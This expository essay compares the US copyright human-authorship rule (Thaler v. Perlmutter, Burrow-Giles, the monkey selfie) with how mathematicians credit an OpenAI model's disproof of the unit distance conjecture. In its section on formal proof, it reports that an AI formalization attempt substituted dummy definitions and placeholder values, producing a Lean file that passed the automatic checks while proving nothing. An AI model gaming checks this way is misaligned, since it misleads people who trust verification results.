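# The human-author rule in US copyright law and the question of who gets credit for AI-generated mathematics

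## Copyright, authorship and credit

US copyright law protects a work only if a human created it. People have tested this human-authorship requirement with a photograph that a monkey took of itself and an image that a computer scientist said his AI system had made alone. Mathematicians now face a similar-sounding question, because AI systems have started to solve problems that had been open for decades. Some mathematicians hold that only humans should get credit for a mathematical result. Whether the copyright rule is a precedent for that position depends on what copyright and mathematical credit each reward, and on what "author" means in each.

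In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. Nine mathematicians then explained and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They put their names on the paper, taking credit for the explanation, but introduced the theorem as "due to an internal model at OpenAI" and credited no human with the solution.

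### The unit distance result

The unit distance problem concerns how many pairs of dots on a sheet of paper can lie exactly an inch apart. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and nine in a three-by-three grid give twelve. The problem asks how fast the largest possible count grows with the number of dots, $n$. Erdős showed that a square grid with carefully chosen spacing yields about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. Since $\log\log n$ grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1, and the count grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and most specialists agreed.

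OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, there is a set of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance one. The model found these arrangements. In earlier constructions, the gain in the exponent shrank as $n$ grew, but here it stays fixed.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $x+yi$ with $x$ and $y$ whole and $i$ the square root of $-1$. The model replaced these with richer number systems and let their degree $f$, roughly their dimension, grow without limit. Each system yields a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with $f$ complex coordinates. The lattice contains a large set of steps that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded window and keeps only the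 first coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. Any two points separated by one of those steps are then exactly one unit apart. The average number of unit-distance partners per point grows at least as fast as $e^{af}$, and the number of points, $n$, grows no faster than $e^{bf}$, for fixed positive $a$ and $b$. So each point has, on average, at least $n^{a/b}$ partners, a fixed power of $n$.

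OpenAI says the problem was solved "in a completely automated fashion". The model received an AI-written prompt that asked for a proof or a disproof without hinting at which was correct. People studied the answer closely only after an automated grading system had rated it very likely correct. Staff then checked and rewrote the argument with AI help, and outside mathematicians confirmed it. The manuscript is a human-edited exposition that reprints the model's original answer in full. People did choose the general target, since OpenAI (2026) was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

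The manuscript's only listed author is "OpenAI", but Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, credits "a team at OpenAI" and names its members: Lijie Chen, who used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who verified the output. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch remarked on the lack of human co-authors, and he suggested in the comments that perhaps those three should have been authors. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel". Gasarch deferred to him. On Bubeck's view, the credit belongs to everyone who helped build the model.

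Mathematicians outside the company have since improved the result under their own names. Alon and colleagues shortened the argument to a few pages and calculated that their version gives a $\delta$ of about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Sawin raised $\delta$ to 0.014.

### Three meanings of "author"

"Author" can mean the first owner of the copyright in a text. It can also mean a listed author, who is named at the head of a paper, takes credit for it and is responsible for its contents. People often use the word for whoever found the result, whether or not that person wrote anything down.

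These roles came apart long before AI. Suppose a retired senator tells her life story to a freelance ghostwriter, who writes every sentence of the memoir. The senator's name goes on the cover. The copyright starts with the ghostwriter, who chose the words, and reaches the senator only if a contract transfers it. (Had the ghostwriter been the senator's employee, writing as part of the job, the memoir would be a work made for hire, and the law would treat the senator as its author from the start.)

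Mathematics also has results named after people who didn't discover them. Johann Bernoulli discovered l'Hôpital's rule, a way of finding the limit of a fraction whose top and bottom both shrink to zero. The Marquis de l'Hôpital, who was paying Bernoulli for his discoveries, published it in a 1696 textbook.

In *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch imagines two professors who prove a theorem, have their graduate student write it up, and leave their own names off the paper to help her career. The student is the listed author. If the wording is hers, she is also the first owner of the copyright. Readers could not learn from the paper that the professors found the theorem.

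In the unit distance case, the model found the result and a company is the listed author. The copyright question is more complicated because people and the model each wrote some of the manuscript's sentences.

### How US copyright works

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a particular original expression for a limited time, usually the author's life plus 70 years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Basics* lists those three among the rights that the Copyright Act of 1976 gives an owner.

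Federal copyright covers a work only if it is original and fixed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* defines a work as original if a human author created it independently, without copying, and it has a minimal degree of creativity. The Supreme Court has used the words "spark" and "modicum" for the amount of creativity needed. A work is fixed when the author has set it down in a tangible form, such as paper, film or a computer file. An improvised lecture that nobody records is not covered, however original it is.

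Copyright protects a work automatically from the moment it is fixed, without an application, a notice or a fee. The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, handles registration. Its *Copyright in General* explains that registration is generally voluntary, but the owner of a US work must register before suing anyone for infringement. The Office examines applications and refuses some of them, and applicants can challenge a refusal in court. A dispute about whether an AI can be an author may therefore reach a judge even if nobody has copied anything.

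Material that no one owns and anyone may use is in the public domain. Some works enter the public domain when their copyright expires. Other material, including ideas and discoveries, never had copyright protection. A person may, however, claim copyright in a written description of an idea, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Toolkit*.

### How credit works in mathematics

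Credit is a research community's recognition that someone found, proved or explained a result. It depends largely on priority, meaning who got there first. In October 2025 OpenAI representatives, including Bubeck, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems. Experts including Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems, pointed out that humans had already solved them. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that Bubeck backed down and deleted the post. GPT-5's proofs may have been good, but the claim failed because they were not the first.

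Being listed as an author is the most visible form of credit for a paper, though it conveys less than outsiders might expect. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, as the nine who explained the unit distance proof did, so the order does not show who contributed most. Some people decline authorship. In another of Gasarch's scenarios, a mathematician makes a conjecture and does some work on it, others solve it, and she declines their offer of co-authorship because she doesn't really understand the final paper. Her reason makes sense if authors are responsible for a paper's contents as well as credited for them.

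Citations give credit to earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, wrote that professional norms require mathematicians to cite work whose ideas influenced their own, and that OpenAI's paper did not properly reference several closely related ideas. If a human had left them out, readers would assume that the person had not known of them. Wood wrote that the model is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work", which makes the same assumption hard to apply to it. Wood told Scientific American that a human who knew the earlier results and did not credit them would be guilty of "professional malpractice". Citations also have a small effect on whom later readers remember. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) has "OpenAI" in its reference list where a person's name would normally go.

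Theorem names are the longest-lasting form of credit and the least reliable. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, observes that these names do not always record priority accurately, but that they tie a result to a person, a school or a style of thought. Enayat argues that AI-generated proofs disturb this, because their origins are spread across mathematicians, models, formal libraries and institutions. Mathematicians can disagree about attribution even when no AI is involved. Gasarch (2026), in *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!*, describes a conjecture about sums and products that some attribute to Erdős alone and others to Erdős and Endre Szemerédi, because Erdős proposed it in 1976 and the two published progress on it together in 1983. Four people have now found a counterexample to the version for real numbers, and there was no doubt about whom to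 name for that result.

Credit for a proof can bring prize money and help a mathematician get a job. In 1982 Erdős offered \$300 for settling the unit distance question, and by 1995 he was offering \$500 for a proof or a disproof. Bloom concluded that the AI had "solved a \$500 Erdős problem", which leaves open who, if anyone, should collect the money. Credit matters more in hiring and promotion, where universities look at what a candidate has proved and where it was published. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation" had a human written it. Such a paper would have greatly helped a young mathematician on the job market.

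Courts do not enforce the customs for crediting theorems. A mathematician whose text is copied may be able to sue for copyright infringement, but one who loses credit for a theorem has to persuade colleagues, editors and prize committees. These groups follow custom, which they can change without legislation.

### AI-generated work, AI-assisted work and formal proof

Material is AI-generated if the system determined its expression or its proof, and AI-assisted if a person determined them and used the system as a tool. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Gasarch called the unit distance proof AI-generated, trusting the account in Alon and colleagues, while the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that it was AI-assisted. Gasarch acknowledged in Computational Complexity that there may be a continuum between the two categories.

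The terms "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" are hard to apply partly because one document can contain both kinds of work. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then refined the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The proof is therefore AI-generated, while the edited manuscript is better described as AI-assisted. Credit depends mostly on the argument and copyright on the wording, so anyone who asks whether "the paper" is AI-generated has to say whether they mean the proof or the text.

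Other authors have divided the work differently. According to the disclosure in *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026), the human author alone developed the method, and AI assisted with coding and running experiments. This is a clear case of AI assistance if the disclosure is accurate. In *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026), the author "directed and audited" an AI tool, Aristotle, that translated the theorem and its proof into a language a computer can check.

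Such a translation produces a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The formal version of the unit distance proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) takes 14,831 lines of Lean and assumes only two results, both from earlier human work. A formal proof contains no evidence about who found the argument, but it changes what a listed author has to answer for, because a skeptical reader can run the checker instead of trusting anyone's word about the individual steps.

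Formal verification also does not remove the need for human judgment. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another attempt to formalize the unit distance proof with an AI system. Lean's mathematical library lacked most of the number theory the proof needed, so the system put a dummy record in place of a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file passed the automatic checks but, in the paper's words, "proves nothing real". A person still has to confirm that the definitions mean what mathematicians take them to mean. For the successful version in *Beyond the Library*, the researchers compared the two assumed results with their original sources by hand.

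## Why US copyright law requires a human author

Judges and Copyright Office staff inferred the human-author requirement from the word "author" and the rules that surround it. Neither the US Constitution nor the Copyright Act of 1976 explicitly requires an author to be human. The requirement developed over more than a century, mostly in disputes unrelated to computers. A federal appeals court first applied it to an AI system's work in 2025, in a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture with his system as its only author.

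### The Constitution and the Oscar Wilde photograph

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress give "Authors and Inventors" exclusive rights in their "Writings and Discoveries" for limited times, to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Copyright comes from the half about authors, and patents from the half about inventors. The clause protects nothing until Congress passes a statute, so a court may have to ask both whom the Constitution allows Congress to protect and whom Congress has chosen to protect.

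In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution allows Congress to protect photographs by copyright. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, had made a portrait of Oscar Wilde. Burrow-Giles printed 85,000 copies, and a trial court ordered it to pay Sarony \$610. The company argued that Congress had no such power, since a photograph is not a writing and has no author because a camera merely transfers the appearance of an existing object to a plate.

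The justices rejected this. Congress had protected maps and charts since 1790, when some of the men who drafted the Constitution were in office, so "Writings" could not mean only text. The justices used a dictionary definition of "author", "he to whom anything owes its origin", and held that Congress could protect photographs that represent the "original intellectual conceptions of the author". Sarony's portrait qualified because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. The justices said the company's argument might be right about an ordinary photograph made without such choices, but they did not decide that question.

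The Copyright Office later cited this decision when it refused Thaler's application. The decision gives the refusal less support than the citation suggests, because nobody in 1884 claimed that the camera was the author. The Court decided only that a man who used a machine could be an author. The decision does supply a test for authorship, which is whether the work gives visible form to someone's own mental conception.

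The justices drew on a recent English case about a photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of a London studio had sent an employee to take the picture and then registered themselves as its authors. The English judges ruled that the employee was the author, and the owners lost their lawsuit. Under the current US rule on works made for hire, the owners would be considered the authors.

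### The Copyright Office's manuals

The Copyright Office first wrote about computers as possible authors in its 1966 annual report. The Office wrote that the "crucial question" was whether a work was basically one of human authorship, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine had conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. Those elements included literary, artistic or musical expression and the selection and arrangement of material.

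The Office turned this into a rule in 1973, in the first edition of the *Compendium*, its manual of registration practices. Material had to owe its "origin to a human agent". The second edition, in 1984, derived the same rule from the word "authorship". The current edition instructs staff to refuse to register a work if a human did not create it. Its examples are works produced by nature, animals or plants, and works that a machine produces randomly or automatically without creative input from a human author.

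Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, objects that these manuals lack the force of law and that the Office never opened the rule to public comment. But the courts have used the manuals mainly as evidence of what "author" meant when Congress wrote the 1976 Act. Only the 1966 report and the 1973 manual can be evidence of that, because the 1984 edition came after the Act.

In 1974, Congress created a commission to study copyright and new technology. Its final report, in 1978, compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what a human directs it to do. That described most computers of the 1970s reasonably well, but it fits badly with the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, because the model's prompt did not reveal whether the conjecture was true. The commission's view is good evidence of how people understood the word "author"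 in 1976, but it is a poor reason to keep that understanding today.

### A revealed book and a wildflower garden

Two appeals courts considered works attributed to nonhuman creators before AI raised the issue. In 1990 Kristen Maaherra began giving away copies of the *Urantia Book* on computer disk. The Urantia Foundation, which had published the book in 1955, sued her. Both sides believed that celestial beings had delivered the book's teachings through a patient of a Chicago psychiatrist. Maaherra admitted copying the book but argued that it had no copyright because no human had created it.

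In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, Judge Schroeder (1997) acknowledged that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship". The court nevertheless held that a book attributed to celestial beings needed some element of human creativity, because Congress had not meant to protect the creations of divine beings. It found that element in the work of a psychiatrist's followers, who chose and worded the questions put to the celestial beings and so shaped the order and arrangement of the answers. That was enough for a copyright in the book as a whole, but a single revelation taken out of context would have been like a fact, which anyone may copy.

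The Foundation therefore kept its copyright, even though it had wrongly described the book as a work made for hire when it renewed the registration. Schroeder noted that the Foundation had never employed any of the spiritual beings. Government lawyers later listed *Urantia* among cases in which courts rejected copyright in works allegedly authored by nonhumans. The principle is accurate, but the listing is misleading because the court upheld the copyright on the basis of a modest human contribution.

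In the second case, the court denied copyright despite a large human contribution. In 1984 the painter Chapman Kelley created two enormous ovals of wildflowers in Chicago's Grant Park. He chose around 50 species, designed the layout so the colors would change through the season, and had volunteers plant at least 200,000 seedlings. In 2004 the park authority cut the garden to less than half its size and made the ovals rectangular. Kelley sued under a statute that lets some visual artists object to the distortion of their work, but only if copyright covers the work.

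Judge Sykes (2011), in *Chapman Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, accepted that the garden was original but held that it lacked the authorship and fixation copyright requires. A garden changes too much to count as fixed, and natural forces, not the gardener's intellect, determine most of its form. "Authors of copyrightable works must be human," Sykes wrote, citing a treatise and the 1984 manual. This is the clearest statement of the requirement in any case before Thaler's, although Kelley was human and lacked only enough control over the result to count as its author. Sykes added that a written or drawn plan of the garden could have had a copyright.

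### Thaler's application

Thaler built an AI system that he called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. On May 19, 2019, he applied to register the picture, according to the decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). He listed the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the copyright claimant. Where the form asks what the author created, he wrote "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine".

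The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because "a human being did not create the work". Thaler asked it to reconsider. He confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the human-authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in statute or case law. He also argued that court decisions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle a question about computers. The Office refused again, and he appealed to its Review Board.

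By then he was also relying on the rule for works made for hire. He argued that because companies can be authors under that rule, the law already accepts non-human authors, and that he should own the copyright as the machine's employer. The Board rejected his claim in February 2022. It accepted his statement that no human had contributed creatively, and it found no contract between him and the machine.

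Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. In the trial court he claimed for the first time that he had instructed and directed the AI. The judge held that it was too late to change the facts on which the Office had based its decision, and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She also rejected the work-made-for-hire argument, because that rule determines who owns a copyright and she found that this picture had never had one. Thaler appealed.

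### How the D.C. Circuit read the Copyright Act

In her opinion for the three-judge panel, issued on March 18, 2025, Judge Patricia Millett began by noting that the Act does not define "author". The panel instead drew seven inferences from what the rest of the Act presupposes about authors.

| Subject | Rule in the Act | Inference about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists. | A machine cannot own property. |
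| Duration | Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. | A machine has no life in this sense. |
| Heirs | After the author's death, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to end earlier transfers. | A machine has no family. |
| Signatures | An owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright. | A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one. |
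| Domicile | The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile. | A machine has neither. |
| Intention | Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work. | A machine has no mind and intends nothing. |
| Tools | The Act treats machines as devices that people own, use and repair. | A machine helps an author and is not one. |

These inferences are not equally good. The one about domicile is weak, because a rule that protects authors whatever their nationality does not obviously exclude an author with none. The claim about intention rests on a view of machine minds for which the panel offered no evidence. The panel itself conceded that some human authors have lacked the first item on the list, the ability to own property. In the 19th century, copyright protected books by married women, although the law often denied them this ability.

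Millett wrote that no single provision states a necessary condition for being an author, since many authors, for example, have no children. She argued that all the provisions make sense together if authors are human, and that many stop making sense if "author" is replaced with "machine". The Act would then refer to a machine's widow, nationality and death, and would treat machines both as authors and as the tools that authors use.

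The panel found further support in history. When Congress uses a term with a settled official meaning, courts presume that it intends that meaning. The Office had adopted its rule by 1973, the commission on new technology agreed with it, and Congress used "author" in 1976 without objecting to the rule. Congress also did not change the rule afterward, while courts were applying it in cases such as *Kelley*. The panel also cited the Ninth Circuit's 2018 monkey selfie decision, but only as strongly implying the same rule.

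### What the court left undecided

The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution itself requires a human author. The panel did not decide this question because it could resolve the case on the statute alone. If the Office is right, Congress could not extend copyright to works by machines without a constitutional amendment; otherwise, it could do so through ordinary legislation.

The panel also did not decide whether building and using the system made Thaler its output's author. It held that he had waived this argument, meaning that he had lost the right to raise it, so it did not consider the argument's merits. The trial judge had found that he gave up the argument during the Copyright Office proceedings, and he responded to that finding with a single sentence in his opening brief on appeal. Millett wrote that the rule requires the author to be a human being, "the person who created,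 operated, or used artificial intelligence", which left open that the user or even the builder of a system might qualify in another case.

Thaler disputes that he gave up any claim to authorship. His side points out in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Abbott, 2026) that he denied only "traditional" human authorship and told the Office that he was the system's user and programmer. The Office, not Thaler, wrote the words "without any creative contribution from a human actor." But his form named the machine as the only author, so an examiner could hardly have read it as a claim that Thaler was one.

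Thaler named no human author, so the panel did not need to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work. It called disagreements on that subject "neither here nor there".

### The Supreme Court declines the case

After the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the appeal in May 2025, Thaler turned to the Supreme Court. On October 9, Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the justices to decide whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court is free to turn down such requests for review. Yanisky-Ravid, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and other academics supported the petition in a *Brief of Amici Curiae*.

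The government at first waived its right to respond, but the Court then requested a response, as Solicitor General Sauer (2025) noted in a letter asking for more time. In January, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) defended the ruling. It also argued that the Court should decline the case even if the subject was important, because no appeals court had decided the question differently and Thaler's unusual application raised only the question of whether a machine can be the author, not the more common one of when a person who uses AI is the author.

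Abbott replied that waiting for appeals courts to disagree would take years, during which the Office's policy would hold back American artists and AI companies. He contrasted that policy with UK law, which treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. Because that author is a person, the comparison supports copyright for AI output but not recognizing the AI as the author.

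The Court denied the petition on March 2, 2026, without deciding whether AI systems can be authors. It hears only a small share of the petitions it receives, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to take a case. They may decline one because the lower courts agree, because its facts are awkward, or because they expect a better one later, and they usually give no reason. The denial left in place the D.C. Circuit's decision, which binds federal trial courts in Washington. Appeals courts elsewhere may disagree with it, but in practice the Copyright Office requires a human author for applications from every state.

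### Objections to the court's reading

Abbott's first objection is that the Act protects "original works of authorship" without mentioning humans. Another part of the same section denies copyright to ideas, methods and discoveries, so Congress could have excluded works by machines too, but it did not. On this view, the references to widows and lifetimes show only that most authors in 1976 were people, not that the Act requires them to be.

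Thaler relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something", and the D.C. Circuit replied that a court has to read a word together with the rest of the statute. The court's argument is stronger than Thaler's, though not by as much as its seven inferences suggest. We would expect Congress to write rules with humans in mind whether it had decided to exclude machines or had never thought about them. The reports and manuals from before 1976 matter because they show that officials had thought about machines.

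Abbott also cites the Act's definition of an anonymous work, "of which no natural person is identified as author", which he takes to cover works that have no human author. But the full definition concerns whether the copies identify a natural person as author, so it fits a novel published without its author's name and does not show that Congress had works without human authors in mind.

The work-made-for-hire rule raises an objection that is harder to answer. Under that rule, the employer "is considered the author". Employers include companies and governments, so the law has had nonhuman authors for over a century. Millett's reply relies on the word "considered". Millett argues that a human creates the work and the law instantly transfers the status of author to the employer. If Congress had thought a company could be an author in the ordinary sense, it would have written that the employer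 *is* the author.

But Congress was not always that careful. Abbott found that the Act's definition of a "United States work" covers works whose authors are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country. Congress called organizations authors there without using the word "considered". This definition undercuts the panel's claim that Congress avoided using "author" by itself for nonhuman entities, and the panel's opinion does not discuss it.

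The work-made-for-hire rule supports Abbott's general point more than it supports Thaler's case. The rule makes an employer the author "for purposes of" the whole copyright title, so a definition elsewhere in that title would naturally call the employer an author. But every such work still begins with someone who made it. As Sauer and colleagues argued, a creator must either take a job or sign a written agreement before the rule applies, and a machine can do neither. The rule therefore shows that a nonhuman can be the legal author of a work, but not that a work can acquire copyright when no human created it.

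Abbott also argued from property law that the owner of an AI system should own what it produces, just as the owner of a cow owns her calf and the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The government replied that the Act separates ownership of an object from ownership of a copyright. If the Creativity Machine had painted on canvas, Thaler might well own the canvas, but the picture would still need an author for him to have a copyright in it.

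Abbott's objection with the greatest practical reach is that courts protect photographs whose makers had little control over the result. A bystander can have a copyright in a snapshot of an arrest because she noticed a commotion and pressed the button at the right time. In an old decision, an appeals court wrote that a copyist whose hand slips at "a clap of thunder" may adopt the accident and copyright it. Abbott wrote that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, so it is arbitrary to demand more of people who use AI. He added that in a 2017 case about cheerleading uniform designs, the Supreme Court had told courts to consider how a design looks and not how its creator made it.

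Sauer and colleagues responded that no one in the photography cases had tried to register a work with the camera as its sole author. The 2017 case, they wrote, was about how to separate decoration from useful objects, not who can be an author. Both replies are sound, and together they are enough to reject Thaler's application. But they do not explain why pressing a shutter at the right moment is enough for authorship when running an AI system may not be. A court will have to explain that when a human applicant claims to be the author of an AI-generated picture.

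### Reasons from wording and reasons from purpose

Most of the reasons for the decision in *Thaler* depend on the wording of the Copyright Act, including the seven inferences, the argument about "considered" and the presumption about what Congress meant in 1976. These reasons explain why US law requires a human author, but they do not show that it should. Congress could remove their force by amending the Act, unless the Constitution turns out to forbid it. They also do not apply to a field without such a statute, because a rule about widows and termination rights has no bearing on how that field rewards people.

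In *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, Crouch (2026) observed that the government's brief relied entirely on statutory interpretation and avoided arguments about innovation and economic impact. The government won without having to defend the human-authorship requirement as good policy.

The reasons for the rule that could apply outside copyright law concern copyright's purpose. The Supreme Court has long treated the author's reward as a way to encourage original works that benefit the public. Such works are expensive to create and cheap to copy, so the law gives authors a temporary monopoly. On this account, a copyright in a machine's name would be pointless. The D.C. Circuit noted that machines, including the Creativity Machine, "do not respond to economic incentives", and that Thaler had not explained how denying them authorship would lead to fewer original works.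 People who use AI can still earn a copyright through their own contributions.

Abbott draws the opposite conclusion from the same purpose. He focuses on the incentive copyright gives to people who build AI systems, pay to run them and publish the output. If anyone may copy that output freely, those people have less reason to produce it. He quotes a House committee, which wrote in 1909 that Congress grants copyright "primarily for the benefit of the public", and infers that a work's value to the public should matter more than who or what made it.

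The court made a good argument against rewarding the machine, but it only partly answered Abbott. Someone who spends heavily on a system that works alone may receive no copyright for what it produces, so they might spend less. How much the public would lose depends on how many such works people would make without copyright. Abbott cited a forecast that AI could add \$4.4 trillion a year to corporate profits, but the forecast does not measure how much of that depends on copyright. The panel had no figures on this either and left the question to Congress.

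The incentive argument also depends on the fact that machines don't respond to economic incentives, which can change. Millett acknowledged that people might one day build creative machines that do, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*. She said Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines when they arrived.

*Burrow-Giles* suggests that copyright has a different purpose, which is to protect what a person's mind has created. The Office relied on this idea when it told Thaler that copyright covers the fruits of intellectual labor "founded in the creative powers of the mind". Unlike the incentive argument, this rationale does not depend on whether the creator wants money. It does assume that the creator has a mind, so it excludes AI systems only if they lack one or if only human minds count.

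Neither purpose justifies giving the copyright to the person most closely involved with the machine. Someone who contributed no expression needed no incentive to create it, and the work did not come from that person's mind. US law leaves a work with no human author in the public domain, so Thaler, who built, owned and ran the Creativity Machine, has no copyright in the picture it made.

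## The monkey selfie: what was decided and what was not

In 2011 a crested macaque on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi photographed itself with a camera that belonged to David Slater, a British wildlife photographer. The photo led to two disputes, which people often treat as one. In the first, Slater said that he held the copyright, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, said that nobody did. No judge ruled on that dispute. In the second, the animal rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater in the monkey's name and lost because the Copyright Act does not let animals sue.

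### Slater and Wikimedia

British newspapers printed the macaque's pictures in July 2011. Within days a volunteer had uploaded them to Wikimedia Commons, an online library of free-to-use images. Commons listed the portrait as public domain because it "has no human author in whom copyright is vested" (quoted in PBS 2014). Slater asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove it. In August 2014 the foundation published its refusal, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *If a Monkey Takes a Photograph, Who Has the Copyright?* (2014) reproduces. According to the foundation, Slater had left his camera unattended in a national park and a female macaque got hold of it.

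Slater objected that "a monkey pressed the button, but I did all the setting up", according to Consumerist's *Wikimedia* (2014). He said that only one in 10,000 of his images made the money that kept him going, and that this was one of them. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain reports in *This monkey selfie will protect you from AI slop* that Slater put his lost sales at £10,000.

Wikimedia argued that an animal cannot hold a copyright and that no human was the author of this picture. Slater could accept the first claim, because he wanted the copyright for himself and not for the macaque. He disputed only the second.

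### Slater's claim to be the author

Slater's lawyer, Andrew Dhuey, set out the claim for the appeals court in *Brief of Defendants-Appellees David John Slater and Wildlife Personalities, Ltd* (2016). Dhuey wrote that Slater had spent several days in the jungle winning the macaques' trust, and had chosen the width of the lens, the camera's position and its settings. These included autofocus that predicts where a moving subject will be, a motor to wind the camera on between shots, and a flash. Dhuey argued that an animal that sees its reflection in a lens and presses a button does not earn a copyright when "someone else made the critical artistic decisions".

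Napoleon Sarony, who photographed Oscar Wilde, won *Burrow-Giles* with a similar argument. US law also does not clearly require the author to press the shutter. When a photographer fixes a camera with a motion sensor beside a forest path, a passing animal triggers the exposure, but the photographer still decides where the camera points and how the picture will look.

Slater's claim was weaker than Sarony's in one way. Sarony had posed Wilde and drawn out the expression he wanted, while the macaque supplied the pose, grin and timing that made Slater's picture famous. A court could have compared Slater to Chapman Kelley, who lost his case because nature determined most of his wildflower garden's form. That comparison would not have settled the case, because a lens and tripod determine far more of a photograph than a planting plan does of a garden.

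Much would also have depended on what happened in the jungle, and Slater's accounts differed. He told The Guardian (2011) that he had put the camera on a tripod and left it for a few moments. He later wrote that he had kept one hand on the tripod while the macaques played with the remote trigger, and that they had run off with a camera on a separate occasion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Monkey selfies* reports that he also claimed to have framed the shots. If he did, he determined most of what the picture shows apart from the macaque's behavior, but he determined much less if the macaque was carrying the camera. His own book did not help him, because one caption describes a macaque "posing to take its own photograph".

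Slater also compared the monkey to an assistant, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Does Not Monkey Around*. This argument was riskier because in the English case about the cricket team's photograph, the employee was the author and his employers lost. The US rule on works made for hire would favor the employer, but a macaque cannot be an employee. An assistant also follows instructions, while Slater could only put the equipment within the monkey's reach and hope it took a picture.

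If Slater's account is accurate, he had a respectable but uncertain claim. The UK's Intellectual Property Office took a similar view in 2014. It said that an animal could not own a copyright, but that a court would have to decide whether the photographer had made a creative contribution.

### The Copyright Office's example

Two weeks after Wikimedia published its refusal, the US Copyright Office released a draft of the third edition of the *Compendium*, its registration manual. The draft said the Office would not register works produced by animals. *Monkey selfies can't be copyrighted, federal office decides* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reported that the first example was "a photograph taken by a monkey". Another was a mural painted by an elephant. An official told Government Executive that the Office had added real-life examples to avoid confusion (*Monkeys Can't Get a Copyright*, 2014). The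 manual took effect in December 2014.

The government had not settled Slater's dispute, though some newspapers reported that it had. The copyright blog Copyhype pointed out that the manual states that it does not have the force of law. Lowering the Bar's *Copyright Office Weighs in on Monkey Pictures* added that the manual covers registration, and that a copyright exists whether or not anyone registers it.

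The example, a photograph "taken by a monkey", also assumes an answer to the question Slater and Wikimedia were arguing about. Slater's position was that he had taken his picture himself, using a monkey to release the shutter. An examiner applying the manual to it would still have had to decide whether he was right.

### PETA sues for the monkey

In December 2014 Slater published a book of the photographs through Blurb, a self-publishing company in San Francisco. The book named Slater and his company as copyright owners. The following September, PETA and the primatologist Antje Engelhardt sued Slater, his company and Blurb for infringing the copyright of a macaque called Naruto. They asked the federal court in San Francisco for the profits, an order to stop the sales, and permission to manage the copyright on Naruto's behalf.

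They alleged in their complaint that Naruto was "highly intelligent" and used to seeing people handle cameras. They said he understood that pressing the shutter release made a noise and changed his reflection in the lens, and that he pressed it on purpose. People still dispute whether Naruto took the selfie. Wikimedia had described the photographer as female, and Germain reports that it may have been a monkey named Ella.

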